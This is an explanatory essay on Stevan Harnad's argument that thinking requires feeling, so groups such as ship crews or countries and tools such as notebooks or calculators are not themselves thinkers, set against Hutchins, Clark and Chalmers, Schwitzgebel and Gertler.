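# Stevan Harnad's case against distributed and extended cognition

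## What does Harnad mean by cognition, and which claims does he reject?

Distributed cognition and the extended mind are ideas from cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Both place some thinking outside the individual head, in a group of people who work together or in a person's notebook, phone or computer. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad rejects both. He holds that thinking is something the thinker feels, so only a being that can feel can think. In his view, groups and tools therefore never think, though they can help people who do.

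Harnad founded the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and is best known for the symbol grounding problem, which he named in 1990. The problem is how words get their meaning, given that a dictionary explains words only with other words. He argues that at least some words must connect to things through what a body can sense and do.

Harnad built his case against distributed and extended cognition in three texts. *Distributed Processes, Distributed Cognizers and Collaborative Cognition* (Harnad, 2005), published in *Pragmatics & Cognition*, set out the premise about feeling. In 2006 he and the cognitive psychologist Itiel Dror introduced a special issue of that journal with *Distributed Cognition*, which argued from the autonomy of individual thinkers and never mentioned feeling. *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (Dror and Harnad, 2008) is the longest version and combines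 both arguments. Harnad then defended the position against students for years in comment threads on his McGill University course blogs. Each thread is named after the week's reading, as in *11a. Clark, A. & Chalmers, D. (1998) The Extended Mind* (2018). By 2025 both that reading and the 2008 chapter were no longer on the reading list, but Harnad was still teaching the premise (*PSYC 538 Syllabus*, 2025).

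### The two claims

Distributed cognition, in the sense discussed here, owes most to the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. In November 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to study the men who ran its steam plant, and he spent most of a day on the navigation bridge as the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle. He traces his book *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) to that day.

The crew's central job near land is to fix the ship's position, usually once every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a device that shows the bearing of each, and read the bearings out over an intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes them in a log and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart while another sailor measures the depth of the water. The ship lies inside the small triangle where the lines cross. Hutchins and his co-authors called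 fixing the position the team's "most basic computation", and no single sailor carries it out. Hutchins concludes that the team is itself a cognitive system, with cognitive properties that differ from those of its members.

Harnad can accept all of this as a description of the work, but his position rules out the crew itself being a thinker in addition to the individual sailors. He calls what the sailors do collaborative cognition, in which several people each think their own thoughts and exchange the results.

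The extended-mind thesis is that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind when they play the right role in driving that person's thinking. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed it in *The extended mind*.

### Thinking as a felt state

Harnad begins his 2005 argument by objecting that "cognition" is a vague and fashionable word for thinking. To explain what thinking is, he goes back to Descartes, who asked what a person can know beyond doubt. Someone who is thinking cannot doubt that she is thinking, just as someone with a headache cannot doubt that her head hurts. She can doubt nearly everything else about thinking, including how her brain does it, whether other people do it, and even whether it happens inside her head, though Harnad considers it a safe bet that it does. The certainty in both cases comes from the fact that thinking, like having a headache, feels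 like something. Harnad claims that there can no more be unfelt thinking than an unfelt headache.

Unconscious thoughts are an obvious problem for Harnad's view. Since Freud, people have talked freely of thoughts that their owners do not know they are having. Harnad replies with an analogy to headaches. Suppose that headaches normally go with a constricted blood vessel in the head. If a person had the constriction but felt nothing, nobody would want to say that she had an unfelt headache. If her head hurt while every vessel was wide open, she would still have a headache. The constriction may cause pain, or warn of pain to come, but the word "headache" refers to what she feels.

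Harnad also considers a thought in place of the headache. A brain scan detects the activity that normally accompanies thinking "the cat is on the mat", but the person is thinking about nothing in particular. Harnad says she would surely reply that this may be going on in her head, but it is a brain process and not what she is thinking. He then strengthens the case for readers whom Freud has made too willing to accept unfelt thoughts. This time she is consciously thinking that the cat is on the mat, while the scan shows the activity that normally accompanies thinking that it is not. Harnad asks whether she is thinking that as well. If she accepts even this, he offers to point out a brain process that would mean she wants to sign all her property over to him.

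The joke has a point, since people do not normally answer for thoughts they would disown. But the argument depends on how closely "thought" matches "headache". A headache is little more than how it feels. A thought also has content, and it leads to other thoughts and to actions. Someone who identifies thoughts by these effects can accept everything about the blood vessel and still say that the scan has found a thought. Harnad does not refute this view in 2005. He says that the question of unconscious minds is still open, and that Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more things than an explanation needs, allows us to do without them for now.

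He also leaves a gap in his criterion. A brain process is not my thought, he writes, unless I feel that I am thinking it, either at the time or "once my attention is drawn to it". The second condition includes states that a person did not feel until attending to them, which is hard to reconcile with his later view that a belief must be felt to be a belief at all.

Dror and Harnad later treat "mental state", "conscious state" and "felt state" as synonyms. They say that to have a mind is to feel something, whatever the feeling is, and they call a being that thinks a "cognizer". In 2025 Harnad told his students that "consciousness", "awareness" and "qualia" are weasel words for feeling. When a student asked whether "thinking" was a weasel word too, he conceded that in a sense it was, because cognitive science has yet to explain how thinking works.

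### Know-how, breathing and the number sixty-three

Harnad needs a second concept, know-how, because thinkers also do things. Knowing *that* the cat is on the mat is close to thinking it, whereas knowing *how* to play chess or tennis is a skill, which we show by doing it. A tennis player may have learned her backhand with much conscious effort, but once she has it she can use it without thinking about it.

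Harnad declines to exclude know-how from cognition, because the same reasoning would exclude all the unfelt processes by which the brain produces thoughts. He adds that nearly every thought brings some know-how with it. Someone who thinks that the cat is on the mat can work out that "the cat is not on the mat" is false, answer questions about where the cat is, and go and find it. So both the felt state and the capacity to do things need explaining, and unfelt processes in the brain generate both.

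This is why a person can be certain that she is thinking and have no idea how she does it. An adult who is asked for seven times nine feels the answer, sixty-three, but not the search that found it. Harnad gave his students a more surprising example in an earlier thread with the same heading, *11a. Clark, A. & Chalmers, D. (1998) The Extended Mind* (2016). In experiments on mental rotation, people judge whether two pictured objects match, and they take longer the further the second one has been turned, which suggests that they rotate the object in their heads. Harnad says that the rotation happens too fast for anyone to feel, and that the answer comes "on a plate". A student objected that rotating an object in the mind does feel like something. Under the criterion, the only way to settle such a dispute is to ask each person, and Harnad and the student had already given different answers.

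Much of the machinery of cognition is unfelt, so Dror and Harnad need a way to distinguish it from the body's other functions. They call breathing and balance "vegetative" functions, which run by themselves unless a person deliberately takes control, for example by holding her breath. Even then she does not know how her command reaches her lungs, so knowing how we perform a function cannot be what makes it cognitive. Dror and Harnad propose that a capacity is cognitive if we are conscious *while* we exercise it and it feels as if we are causing it.

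They admit at once that this is only a first approximation, and a flawed one, which they promise to fix. The flaw is that people are usually awake while they breathe, too. The closest the chapter comes to a repair is many pages later, when they return to the example of sixty-three. Thinking "sixty-three" is a mental state because the person feels it, but the brain state that found the number is not, because she doesn't feel it, just as she doesn't feel her brain regulating her breath. This puts the boundary within multiplying, between the felt answer and the unfelt search, instead of between multiplying and breathing.

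The three texts do not quite agree on whether to call unfelt processes cognitive. In 2006 Harnad and Dror defined cognition as the internal process that generates what an organism can do, which includes the unfelt search for sixty-three. In 2008 they proposed that only mental states are cognitive, which excludes that search. In 2025 Harnad used the word broadly again, for what people can do (remember, learn, reason, speak) together with the fact that they feel. All three texts equate *mind* with feeling, and the case against thinking groups and thinking notebooks depends on that equation.

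Dror and Harnad reject defining cognition by performance alone, without reference to feeling. They argue that such a definition sets no natural boundary, so anyone can draw the limits of a cognitive system as widely or as narrowly as they please. More seriously, they argue that only consciousness set "cognitive" capacities apart from digestion in the first place. Without it, they contend, there are only functional states, some more complicated than others, and it is just an odd coincidence that every state we used to call cognitive was also felt.

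I find this argument better than the one about the blood vessel, but Hutchins can answer it. He takes cognition to be computation, which separates navigating from digesting without referring to feeling. By that definition, a pocket calculator also has cognition. Harnad would treat this as a flaw in the definition, but Hutchins doesn't have to.

### Other minds and the Turing Test

Defining cognition by feeling raises a problem of its own, because only the one who has a feeling can observe it. Philosophers call this the other-minds problem, and Dror and Harnad regard it as insoluble. They contrast it with the problem of life, which biologists solved by finding that being alive consists entirely of certain observable properties, with no need for a special vital force. Even if we knew every observable property of a creature, it would still make sense to ask whether it feels anything. In daily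 life people rely on what psychologists call mind-reading. They see others behave as they themselves would in pain or fear, and infer that the others feel the same. They are good at this but make mistakes, as when a child thinks that kicking a tree hurts it.

In 2005, Harnad was certain that he himself thinks, considered it highly probable that other people do, and considered it highly improbable that anything besides humans and other animals did at the time.

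Since science cannot study feeling directly, it has to study what people can do, and for this Harnad turns to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. Harnad reads the test as a research programme. Watching a heart may be enough to reveal how it pumps blood, but the brain does far too many things for anyone to work out how it does them by watching. Researchers have to build something that can do what people do, and so find out what it takes. Harnad told a student in 2025 that ten minutes of successful chat prove nothing, and that the machine must be indistinguishable from a person for a lifetime.

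He distinguishes two levels of the test, labelled T2 and T3 in the reading list *Closing Overview of Categorization, Communication and Cognition (2025)*. A machine passes T2, the pen-pal version, if its verbal performance over a lifetime of correspondence is indistinguishable from a human's. T3 adds everything that a human body can do in the world, so only a robot can pass it. Harnad prefers T3 partly because people can do much more than write messages, and partly because of symbol grounding. A candidate that talks about cats should also be able to recognise one and pick it up.

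Harnad says plainly that neither level detects feeling. He argues that if a robot did everything a person does, we would have no better reason to doubt its mind than to doubt our neighbour's. But the two cases are not quite the same, because our neighbour also has a brain like ours and a common ancestry with us, and a robot would have neither. In the *11a. Clark, A. & Chalmers, D. (1998) The Extended Mind* thread, he says that a T3 robot would feel, but he puts "Stevan says" in front of the claim to mark it as his opinion.

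Harnad recognizes that these claims about who can think do not yet establish where a thinker's thinking stops. He grants that the physical process behind his thought that Venus is a distant planet might logically include Venus. No definition of thinking rules this out, but he dismisses it because he finds it about as likely as telekinesis. He even allows that parts of a brain could one day sit outside the skull, connected by radio, and still help to generate a single headache. In 2018 he told his students that felt states can certainly be narrower than the head, since much of what happens there is not felt, and asked them whether such states could also be wider.

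## Why does Harnad say that a group cannot think?

Harnad opens his 2005 paper by rejecting the idea that a felt state could extend beyond one head by being shared among several. If all N members of a company's board have headaches, there are N headaches, and the board itself does not have an additional one. In 2008, Dror and Harnad made the same point about the US Congress. A problem that is a "headache" for Congress causes at most N headaches in its N members, and nobody feels one more.

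The headache in Harnad's test stands for any feeling, so a system passes if it could feel something as a whole. If a board could, Harnad would accept that it could also think, and that its members had together produced real distributed cognition. The test also separates whoever has a feeling from whatever causes it. A mother may call her three children her headache, but even if they caused it, they are not part of her mental state.

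Nobody can run the test that Harnad calls decisive, because the other-minds problem applies to boards as much as to robots. The test specifies what would have to be true for a group to think, but not how to find out whether it is true. Harnad suggests counting thinkers by roll call, since each will report having a mind of her own. But a roll call of a board of N members can produce only N answers, and an N+1st thinker, if there were one, would not be any of the people answering.

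### Counting minds instead of bodies

Dror and Harnad count thinkers by counting minds, because organisms are hard to count. Some theorists regard a whole species as one organism spread over its members, and others regard all life on Earth as one organism, which they call Gaia. Dror and Harnad leave these disputes open and turn to conjoined twins.

Dror and Harnad imagine twins who share every part of their body but have two minds. Both minds are present all the time, whereas in multiple personality disorder the minds take turns. Other people can talk with each twin, and the twins can talk with each other. Biologists might class the twins as one living system, but Dror and Harnad count two cognizers. If the twins had a migraine, there would be two migraines in one head. A baby born with extra limbs is still one cognizer, because it has one mind.

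By the same rule, a sports team or an army unit is not another thinker in addition to its members, because we do not perceive it as having a mind. The twins are the easier case because each of them can speak for themselves.

### Which combinations make one thinker?

Harnad applies his way of counting to a list of cases that combine people, computers and robots.

| Case | Harnad's verdict |
|---|---|
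| Two people, or N people, talk or email | Collaborative cognition |
| One person uses a computer or a database | A person consulting a machine |
| N people share N computers, gather data or write a text together | Collaborative cognition |
| N people, with or without computers, steer a robot that performs like a human | People collaborating through a machine; the robot has not passed the Turing Test |
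| N computers run a robot that passes the Turing Test | Artificial cognition; if the whole system feels, it is one thinker |
| N robots that can each pass the Turing Test email one another and write texts together | Collaborative cognition |

Only the robot run by computers combines several machines into a single thinker. Harnad assumes that its computers, like the regions of a brain, have no thoughts of their own to exchange. They generate one thinker's thoughts, so he calls what they do distributed processing. Some of the computers could be in a remote control station.

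Harnad still has to explain why a robot and N computers count as one machine. He says that a toaster seems to be one machine. But if the toast pops up, hits a bell and sets off a chain of events that ends with toothpaste on an electric brush, it is unclear how many machines there are, or whether the whole is a toaster or a toothbrush. His solution is to count any system that can pass the Turing Test without outside help as one thinking machine.

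The test is meant to explain thinking, and a human part would leave thinking unexplained, so the robot steered by people is ruled out. This is a good reason to reject the robot as an explanation of thinking, but it does not show that the robot and its operators, taken together, feel nothing. Harnad gives no separate argument for that.

Harnad later changed his terminology but kept the same view. In 2008 Dror and Harnad called the activity inside such a robot "distributed cognition", a term Harnad had reserved in 2005 for a thinker made of other thinkers.

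Although Harnad denies that collaboration creates a new mind, he says that all human civilization and knowledge arguably came from it. Speech let people build on each other's thoughts in real time. Writing preserved the results, and print spread them, but both were much slower than conversation. Email and the web then made possible what Harnad calls "skywriting", written exchange at nearly the speed of conversation. If a joint project goes well, many people may be proud of it, each feeling their own pride.

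### The 2006 argument from performance

Harnad and Dror reached the same conclusion in 2006 by comparing what individuals and groups can do. A violinist can read music, they say, but a string quartet cannot, because a quartet is four performers playing together. A conductor does not play the orchestra either. A conductor's audition tests how he directs the players, not how well he plays the oboe.

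Harnad and Dror regard the Turing Test as a test for cognition that only an individual may take. A team of people could easily pass the pen-pal version by posing as one correspondent. Harnad and Dror compare this to a student who sits an exam with friends and hired helpers. It would be cheating, and it would teach us nothing about how a mind works. To prevent it, they require a robot that we can see is a single individual. But a year earlier, Harnad had allowed the robot to be steered by radio from a room full of computers. A robot steered from a room full of people could look exactly the same, so someone would have to check the room.

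A test for group minds would also lack a standard. The ordinary test uses human beings as its standard, but there is no group that everyone already agrees has a mind. Harnad and Dror rightly caution that their questions are "not necessarily decisive". Without a standard, we might fail to recognise a group mind, but that is not evidence that no group has one.

The quartet example also depends on which skill Harnad and Dror choose. A quartet may be unable to read music, but it can perform a piece in four parts, which no violinist can do alone. They could reply that a thinker must be an autonomous system and that a quartet is not one, but they also grant that one autonomous system can be made up of others, as an organism is made up of cells.

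### Slime moulds and thinkers made of thinkers

In biology, many individuals can become one. Amoebae are single-celled organisms that can live on their own, but in certain chemical conditions they join to form a slime mould. The slime mould is itself a living thing, although each amoeba stays alive too. Dror and Harnad suspect that all multicellular life, including ours, began in a similar way.

Harnad accepts that thinkers could in principle combine into a larger thinker. In 2005 he calls this highly improbable. In 2006 he and Dror say that it is logically possible, but that nothing even faintly like it is in sight outside science fiction. So his argument shows only that groups almost certainly do not think, not that they cannot.

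He gives little support for that estimate. Biologists can observe whether a slime mould is alive but not whether it feels, so he has to rely on mind-reading. When we look at a corporation or an ant colony, we do not perceive a mind. Dror and Harnad acknowledge that people can miss minds as well as imagine them, and that we may "perhaps" be missing one in Gaia.

### Organisms, environments and cockpits

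Two of Harnad's opponents reject his account of what cognition is, so they don't need to find an N+1st headache. In *Whence the autonomy?* (2007), a direct reply to the 2006 paper, Kravchenko argued that cognition is a function of living systems in "structural coupling" with an environment, which means roughly that organism and surroundings keep shaping each other. He concluded that cognition is distributed, not something a brain does by itself.

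In *Maturana's Autopoietic Hermeneutics Versus Turing's Causal Methodology for Explaining Cognition*, Harnad answered that an organism's causal links with the world do not make the world part of the organism, and that its cognition stops at the surfaces with which it senses and acts. He complained that Kravchenko's approach, which draws on the biologist Humberto Maturana, leaves unclear what problem cognitive science should solve and what would count as a solution, whereas the Turing Test at least sets a definite task. He and Dror had already compared the wide view of cognition to counting a house as part of the furnace that heats it, which would make it impossible to test how well the furnace controls the temperature.

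Harnad accepted one correction. Some organisms have no brain, so if they cognize at all, they must do it with the rest of their bodies. This moves his boundary from the skull to the skin, but it could weaken his estimate about groups. If single cells could think, a slime mould would be made of thinkers, making it a real candidate for the combined thinker that he and Dror had found only in science fiction.

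Harnad's demand for a definite problem is fair, but Hutchins can meet it with a unit larger than one person. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins asks how an airliner's crew keeps the shape of the wing matched to the plane's speed. As the plane slows to land, the pilots have to extend panels on the wings in steps, or the wings will stop producing enough lift. The right speed for each step depends on the plane's weight.

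On the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a display, finds the card for that weight in a booklet and puts it where both pilots can see it. The pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to the right speeds on the edge of each airspeed dial. They do this about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time. Later they do not have to remember the speeds, because they can see when the needle nears a marker.

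Hutchins says that the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots, remembers the speeds. He denies that the markers improve the pilots' memory. He also treats the ship's navigation team as a cognitive system in its own right. By "cognitive" he means that a system represents information, transforms it and passes it along. He does not claim that a cockpit feels anything, so he and Harnad could agree on every fact about the landing and still disagree about whether the cockpit remembers.

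Harnad argues in his 2007 reply that symbols in a computation need an outside interpreter, whereas a thinker's thoughts have meaning for the thinker. This suggests a further response to Hutchins, who says that the regions between the markers have no permanent labels, so the pilots have to supply their meaning. Hutchins could answer that the pilots are part of the system and not outside interpreters. But the interpreting still happens in the pilots, which is where Harnad locates the thinking. Hutchins's study is valuable either way, because pilot memory alone cannot explain how crews get the speeds right.

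### Could the United States be conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes Harnad's estimate instead. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) uses "conscious" much as Harnad uses "feeling". Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should therefore take seriously the idea that the United States has experiences of its own, in addition to those of its people.

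Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who look like woolly mammoths and behave much like humans. They settle on Earth, make friends and run for office. Each alien's head and hump contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons, and the insects' interactions produce everything the alien does. No insect knows anything about Shakespeare, though the aliens love his plays. Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists should accept these aliens as conscious.

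Harnad could agree. Such a creature could meet his Turing standard, and if its insects could feel, it would be a thinker with other thinkers among its parts. He would only deny that it explained thinking, since those parts would already think.

Other philosophers exclude such creatures with a rule that nothing conscious can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam proposed such a rule for pain in 1965. Schwitzgebel objects with a case from Ned Block. If tiny conscious beings took over the work of your neurons, the rule would imply that you were unconscious, even though you talked and acted exactly as before. Harnad avoids this problem because he never adopted such a rule.

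Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Much of what people see is the work of other people. If 1/300 of this stimulation counts as communication, the country has 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴ connections, as many as a brain. It also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example through the census. Schwitzgebel's argument requires the country to be only about as intelligent as a small mammal. In 2016 he described it as meeting all plausible materialist criteria for consciousness (Schwitzgebel, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*).

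Harnad would not accept that these functions prove that a country feels, because, as he says in his 2007 reply, nobody can explain how or why some functional states are felt. But the lack of an explanation also makes it hard for him to show that a country does *not* feel. He can say that the United States would fail the Turing Test, but so would a rabbit. He can also say that the country does not resemble the animals in which we perceive minds, but Schwitzgebel regards that as a prejudice against beings whose parts are not physically joined.

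Harnad uses Ockham's razor against unconscious minds, but it may not help him against group minds either. Schwitzgebel asks whether a hydrogen atom is an unnecessary extra once we accept that its proton and electron exist. If it isn't, it is unclear why a group mind must be one once we accept that its members have minds.

Harnad gets better support from a suggestion that David Chalmers made but did not endorse, that the country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from how those people are connected. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a mammoth steered by two small beings who sit in its hump and talk constantly. He grants that one might plausibly deny that this mammoth has a mind of its own. The mammoth closely resembles Harnad's robot steered by people, and a board of directors is not much different.

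Schwitzgebel replies that the United States has hundreds of millions of members who exchange vast amounts of information. Brains, too, rely on specialised parts for much of their work. For example, a rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and then alert the rest of the animal.

Philosophers remain divided over whether groups can be conscious. In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer names Kammerer, List, and Tononi and Koch among those who reject group consciousness. Harnad's estimate seems well supported for a board of directors, but he has much less support for it for a country of 300 million people. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given reasons to believe that the United States is conscious or has only challenged materialists to find criteria that exclude it.

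## Why does Harnad count a notebook or a search engine as a tool and not as part of the mind?

A person with a notebook raises a different problem from a board or a country, because there is only one possible thinker. Everyone agrees that the person thinks, but they disagree about whether the notebook can be part of her mind.

Clark and Chalmers begin their case that the mind can extend beyond the head by discussing the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head or press a button to turn it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time needed to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move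 it into place.

Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly count as cognition. But the button sets off the same kind of computation, and the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull. Ruling the button out for that reason would assume what is in dispute. So they propose what Clark later called the parity principle, which says that anything in the world that does a job we would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head is part of the cognitive process.

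To show that beliefs can extend too, Clark and Chalmers introduce Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. This is a standing belief, one that a person holds even when not thinking about it. They say that Otto had the same standing belief, and that it was in his notebook.

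A common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and then looked it up. Clark and Chalmers find this needlessly complicated, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted her memory.

Clark and Chalmers do not count every notebook as part of the mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his, can easily get at the information in it, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs such a history. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail these conditions for most people. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* later excluded mobile access to Google because people do not automatically trust what they find there. The philosopher Ned Block likes to say that the extended mind thesis was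 false in the 1990s but that smartphones have since made it true.

Clark and Chalmers argue that much of cognition, such as retrieving a memory, is unconscious, so the location of consciousness does not settle the location of cognition. They do not claim that consciousness extends, an idea they call "far from plausible" in these cases.

### Toasters, telescopes and exams

Dror and Harnad use a toaster to illustrate their complaint about arbitrary boundaries. A toaster acts on the bread, and they see nothing to gain from treating the two as one state. We could include the bread in the toaster's state, but we could also include the star system Alpha Centauri, since nothing in the universe is completely cut off from anything else.

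This is a good objection to counting everything that affects a thinker as part of her mind, but it is weaker against Clark and Chalmers, whose conditions exclude most of what Otto reads. And unlike the bread, which does none of the toaster's work, the notebook does work that Otto's memory used to do.

Dror and Harnad then present a dilemma. If cognitive states must be mental, and therefore felt, the notebook contributes nothing to them. If they need not be mental, the boundary between user and tool disappears and "cognitive" means only "functional". Clark can accept the second option. When the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa suggested that he and Chalmers were behaviourists, Clark answered that they were both functionalists. In their view, stored information is a belief if it guides a person's reasoning and behaviour in the right way, a condition that a toaster does not meet.

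Dror and Harnad also ask whose state a wide state would be. If a thought included a person's neurons, a remote computer, a library book and a friend's brain, it would be unclear who was thinking it. They compare thinking without a thinker to a migraine that nobody has. For the sake of argument, they assume that the user is the thinker. Clark and Chalmers agree, since they describe Otto himself as a system of organism and outside resources. The remaining question is whether the notebook is part of the user's state or merely input to it.

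Dror and Harnad use a telescope as their example of a tool that aids input. It lets someone see a star she could not otherwise see, but they say it only improves what reaches her eye. A car similarly magnifies the output of a foot on a pedal. They admit that tools can change how people feel. For example, a driver squeezing a large car through a gap may feel as wide as the car. But virtual reality can also change a person's body image, and in both cases they place the mechanism behind the feeling inside the skin.

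In 2006, Harnad and Dror had already given a reason to keep a system's inputs and outputs separate from the system itself, using the example of a furnace and the house it heats. If a simulated aeroplane included its simulated surroundings, nobody could test how well it flew. Similarly, an exam that already contained the answers couldn't test what a student knew.

But Clark and Chalmers do not have to count all of Otto's inputs as part of him. An examiner could test him together with his notebook by asking him for addresses, as in an open-book exam. The questions would still be input and his replies output, so there would still be a boundary, drawn around both Otto and the notebook.

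### Why a radio link is different

Dror and Harnad later adapt Harnad's example of a brain linked by radio. They imagine that the parts of a person's brain that control the left and right sides of her body are moved two miles apart but still coordinate her walking. They say that she would have a widely distributed *body*, and that her case would not show whether cars or calculators are part of the mind.

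A calculator differs from the distant brain part in how it connects to the brain. The brain part exchanges signals with the rest of the brain just as it did inside the skull, while the calculator connects only through the fingers that press its keys and the eyes that read its display.

Chalmers draws the same distinction in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*. He discusses Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through a silicon circuit outside her head, linked to her brain. Even leading opponents of the extended mind accept that such a circuit could be part of her cognition. Chalmers therefore restates the thesis as the claim they reject, that outside things can be part of a person's mind *because* the person perceives them and acts on them, as Otto does when he reads and writes in his notebook.

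Chalmers thinks that by far the best objection to this thesis is that the mind stops at perception and action. He could not recall seeing it in print, though Harnad and Dror had come very close in 2006, when they wrote that cognition "begins and ends at the cognizer's sensor and effector surfaces". Chalmers replies that this boundary makes little difference to explanation, because Otto's notebook explains his walk in much the same way as Inga's memory explains hers.

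### Seven times nine

Suppose someone wants to know what seven times nine is. She might remember it or, if she never learned her tables, use a calculator, look it up in a book or ask a friend. Dror and Harnad ask what difference the method makes, since in every case she feels the answer but not the process that found it. They also describe a man who cannot remember who wrote a line of poetry, goes to sleep, and wakes up with the name Henry Wadsworth Longfellow. They ask how this differs from finding the name on Google.

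Clark and Chalmers argue for the extended mind by reasoning that memory is part of the mind, so a notebook can be too. Harnad accepts that the cases are alike, but he concludes that neither the calculator nor the brain's own retrieval is part of the felt state.

In a comment thread, *11b. Dror, I. & Harnad, S. (2009) Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2016), Harnad gave his students a test for whether something is part of a felt state. The test is to remove it and ask whether the state stops being felt or only changes. If the state only changes, the thing removed was not part of it. Otherwise, he says, the sky would be part of his mental state whenever he looked at it.

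If we take away the calculator or the book, the person who wanted the answer still feels something, perhaps annoyance. If the friend leaves, she loses his help, but he still has his own felt "sixty-three". If a tiny stroke destroyed only her memory of the multiplication tables, she would again lack the answer but would still feel. By Harnad's test, her memory was no more a part of her felt state than the calculator was. Harnad accepts this result, and told his students that whatever happens in unfelt states "could just as well be going on outside the head". So the mind may not include everything that happens in the head.

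Clark and Chalmers have a removal test too, but theirs measures performance. If Otto loses his notebook, he gets worse at finding museums, just as he would if he lost part of his brain. They take this as evidence that the notebook is part of his cognitive system.

Harnad admits that his test is not rigorous. Without the part of the brain that controls breathing, a person would suffocate and stop feeling, but that part does not generate feeling. A student in the same thread described a more awkward case, in which damage to the visual cortex removes a person's experience of colour but leaves her otherwise conscious. If the felt state is her whole experience, it only changes, so by this test the colour area was never part of it, which is hard to believe. If the felt state is her experience of red, it ceases, but it would also cease if someone took away the tomato she was looking at.

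Harnad could repair the test by asking what a felt state always requires. A person can dream of a red tomato when there is no tomato, but presumably not without the brain processes that generate the experience of red. She can also think "sixty-three" without a calculator or memorised multiplication tables.

### What does Inga believe before she remembers?

The disagreement comes from different views of standing beliefs. Harnad wrote in the *11a. Clark, A. & Chalmers, D. (1998) The Extended Mind* thread in 2018 that "a belief has to be felt". He said that he had neither believed nor disbelieved that 2 + 2 = 4 a moment earlier, because he was not thinking about it, but that he believed it now that the subject had come up. In his view, information that is merely stored in the brain is not a belief, so Inga had no belief about the museum's address until she remembered it, and Otto had none until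 he read it.

Clark and Chalmers anticipated this answer. They called it "extreme", but conceded that it might be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief. A weaker rule would require only that a belief be *available* to consciousness. Inga's memory would then qualify, but so would Otto's notebook, since he can become conscious of the address by looking. This is a problem for Harnad's 2005 remark that an unfelt thought may still be his if he would feel it once he attended to it.

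On her way to the museum, Inga may spend several blocks thinking about lunch. Most people would say that she keeps walking towards 53rd Street because she believes the museum is there. Under the stricter rule, Harnad has to say that she has stopped believing it for the moment and that something unfelt is guiding her. He can call this know-how, but he would then have to reclassify much of what people ordinarily call belief.

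The philosopher Brie Gertler accepts a similar consequence in *The Narrow Mind*, where she holds that only occurrent states, the ones present to the mind now, are strictly mental. Like Harnad, she grants that the notebook and the stored memory have the same status, and she excludes both from the mind. But she does not base her argument on a definition of the mind as feeling.

One of her arguments is that the notebook affects what Otto does only by giving him an occurrent belief. If the notebook lists 51st Street and he misreads it as 53rd, he walks to 53rd. Another argument concerns a woman called Elsa, whose beliefs come from a demon that controls her thoughts. The demon could meet all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, which would make it part of Elsa's mind. Yet if Elsa wondered whether a demon was controlling her, she would be wondering about something outside her mind.

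Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin, Ingo, and that each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. The twins would then share the same beliefs, not just similar ones, and Otto would know his own standing beliefs no more directly than Ingo did. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark replies to this kind of worry that private access to memory may be an accident of biology, and that his memories would still be his if scientists found a way for other people to look into them.

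Clark and Chalmers warn that a view like Gertler's reduces the self to a "mere bundle of occurrent states", with nothing to hold it together over time. Gertler answers by comparing a person to a car factory. The cars belong together because they come from the same factory, although the factory is not a car. Similarly, a person's thoughts could belong together because they come from the same organism. Gertler calls this only a sketch, but Harnad could use it too.

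Chalmers counts standing beliefs as part of the mind, but agrees with Harnad that no felt state extends into a notebook. He once thought this was because consciousness needs a faster flow of information than perception can provide, but he gave this up because vision carries an enormous amount of information. He now suggests that consciousness requires information to be *directly* available for controlling thought and action. The information in Otto's notebook is available only indirectly, since it has to travel from the page to his eye, then to his visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that control what he does.

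A standing belief can guide action less directly. It has to be available to consciousness, which then makes it available for action, and Otto can achieve the first step by reading his notebook. Chalmers does not consider this argument conclusive, but it supports what Harnad told his students was a "hunch", that feeling is located in the brain.

### Does Harnad win by definition?

In the *11b. Dror, I. & Harnad, S. (2009) Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* thread, a student objected that if cognitive states are mental states by definition, cognition cannot extend beyond the mind and there is nothing to argue about. Harnad replied that mental states are only a subset of cognitive states, and that some cognitive states are unfelt. He called the line between cognitive functions and vegetative ones, such as breathing, somewhat arbitrary, but said the line between felt and unfelt states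 is not arbitrary at all. In a creature that felt nothing, whether a process was inside or outside would be only an engineering question.

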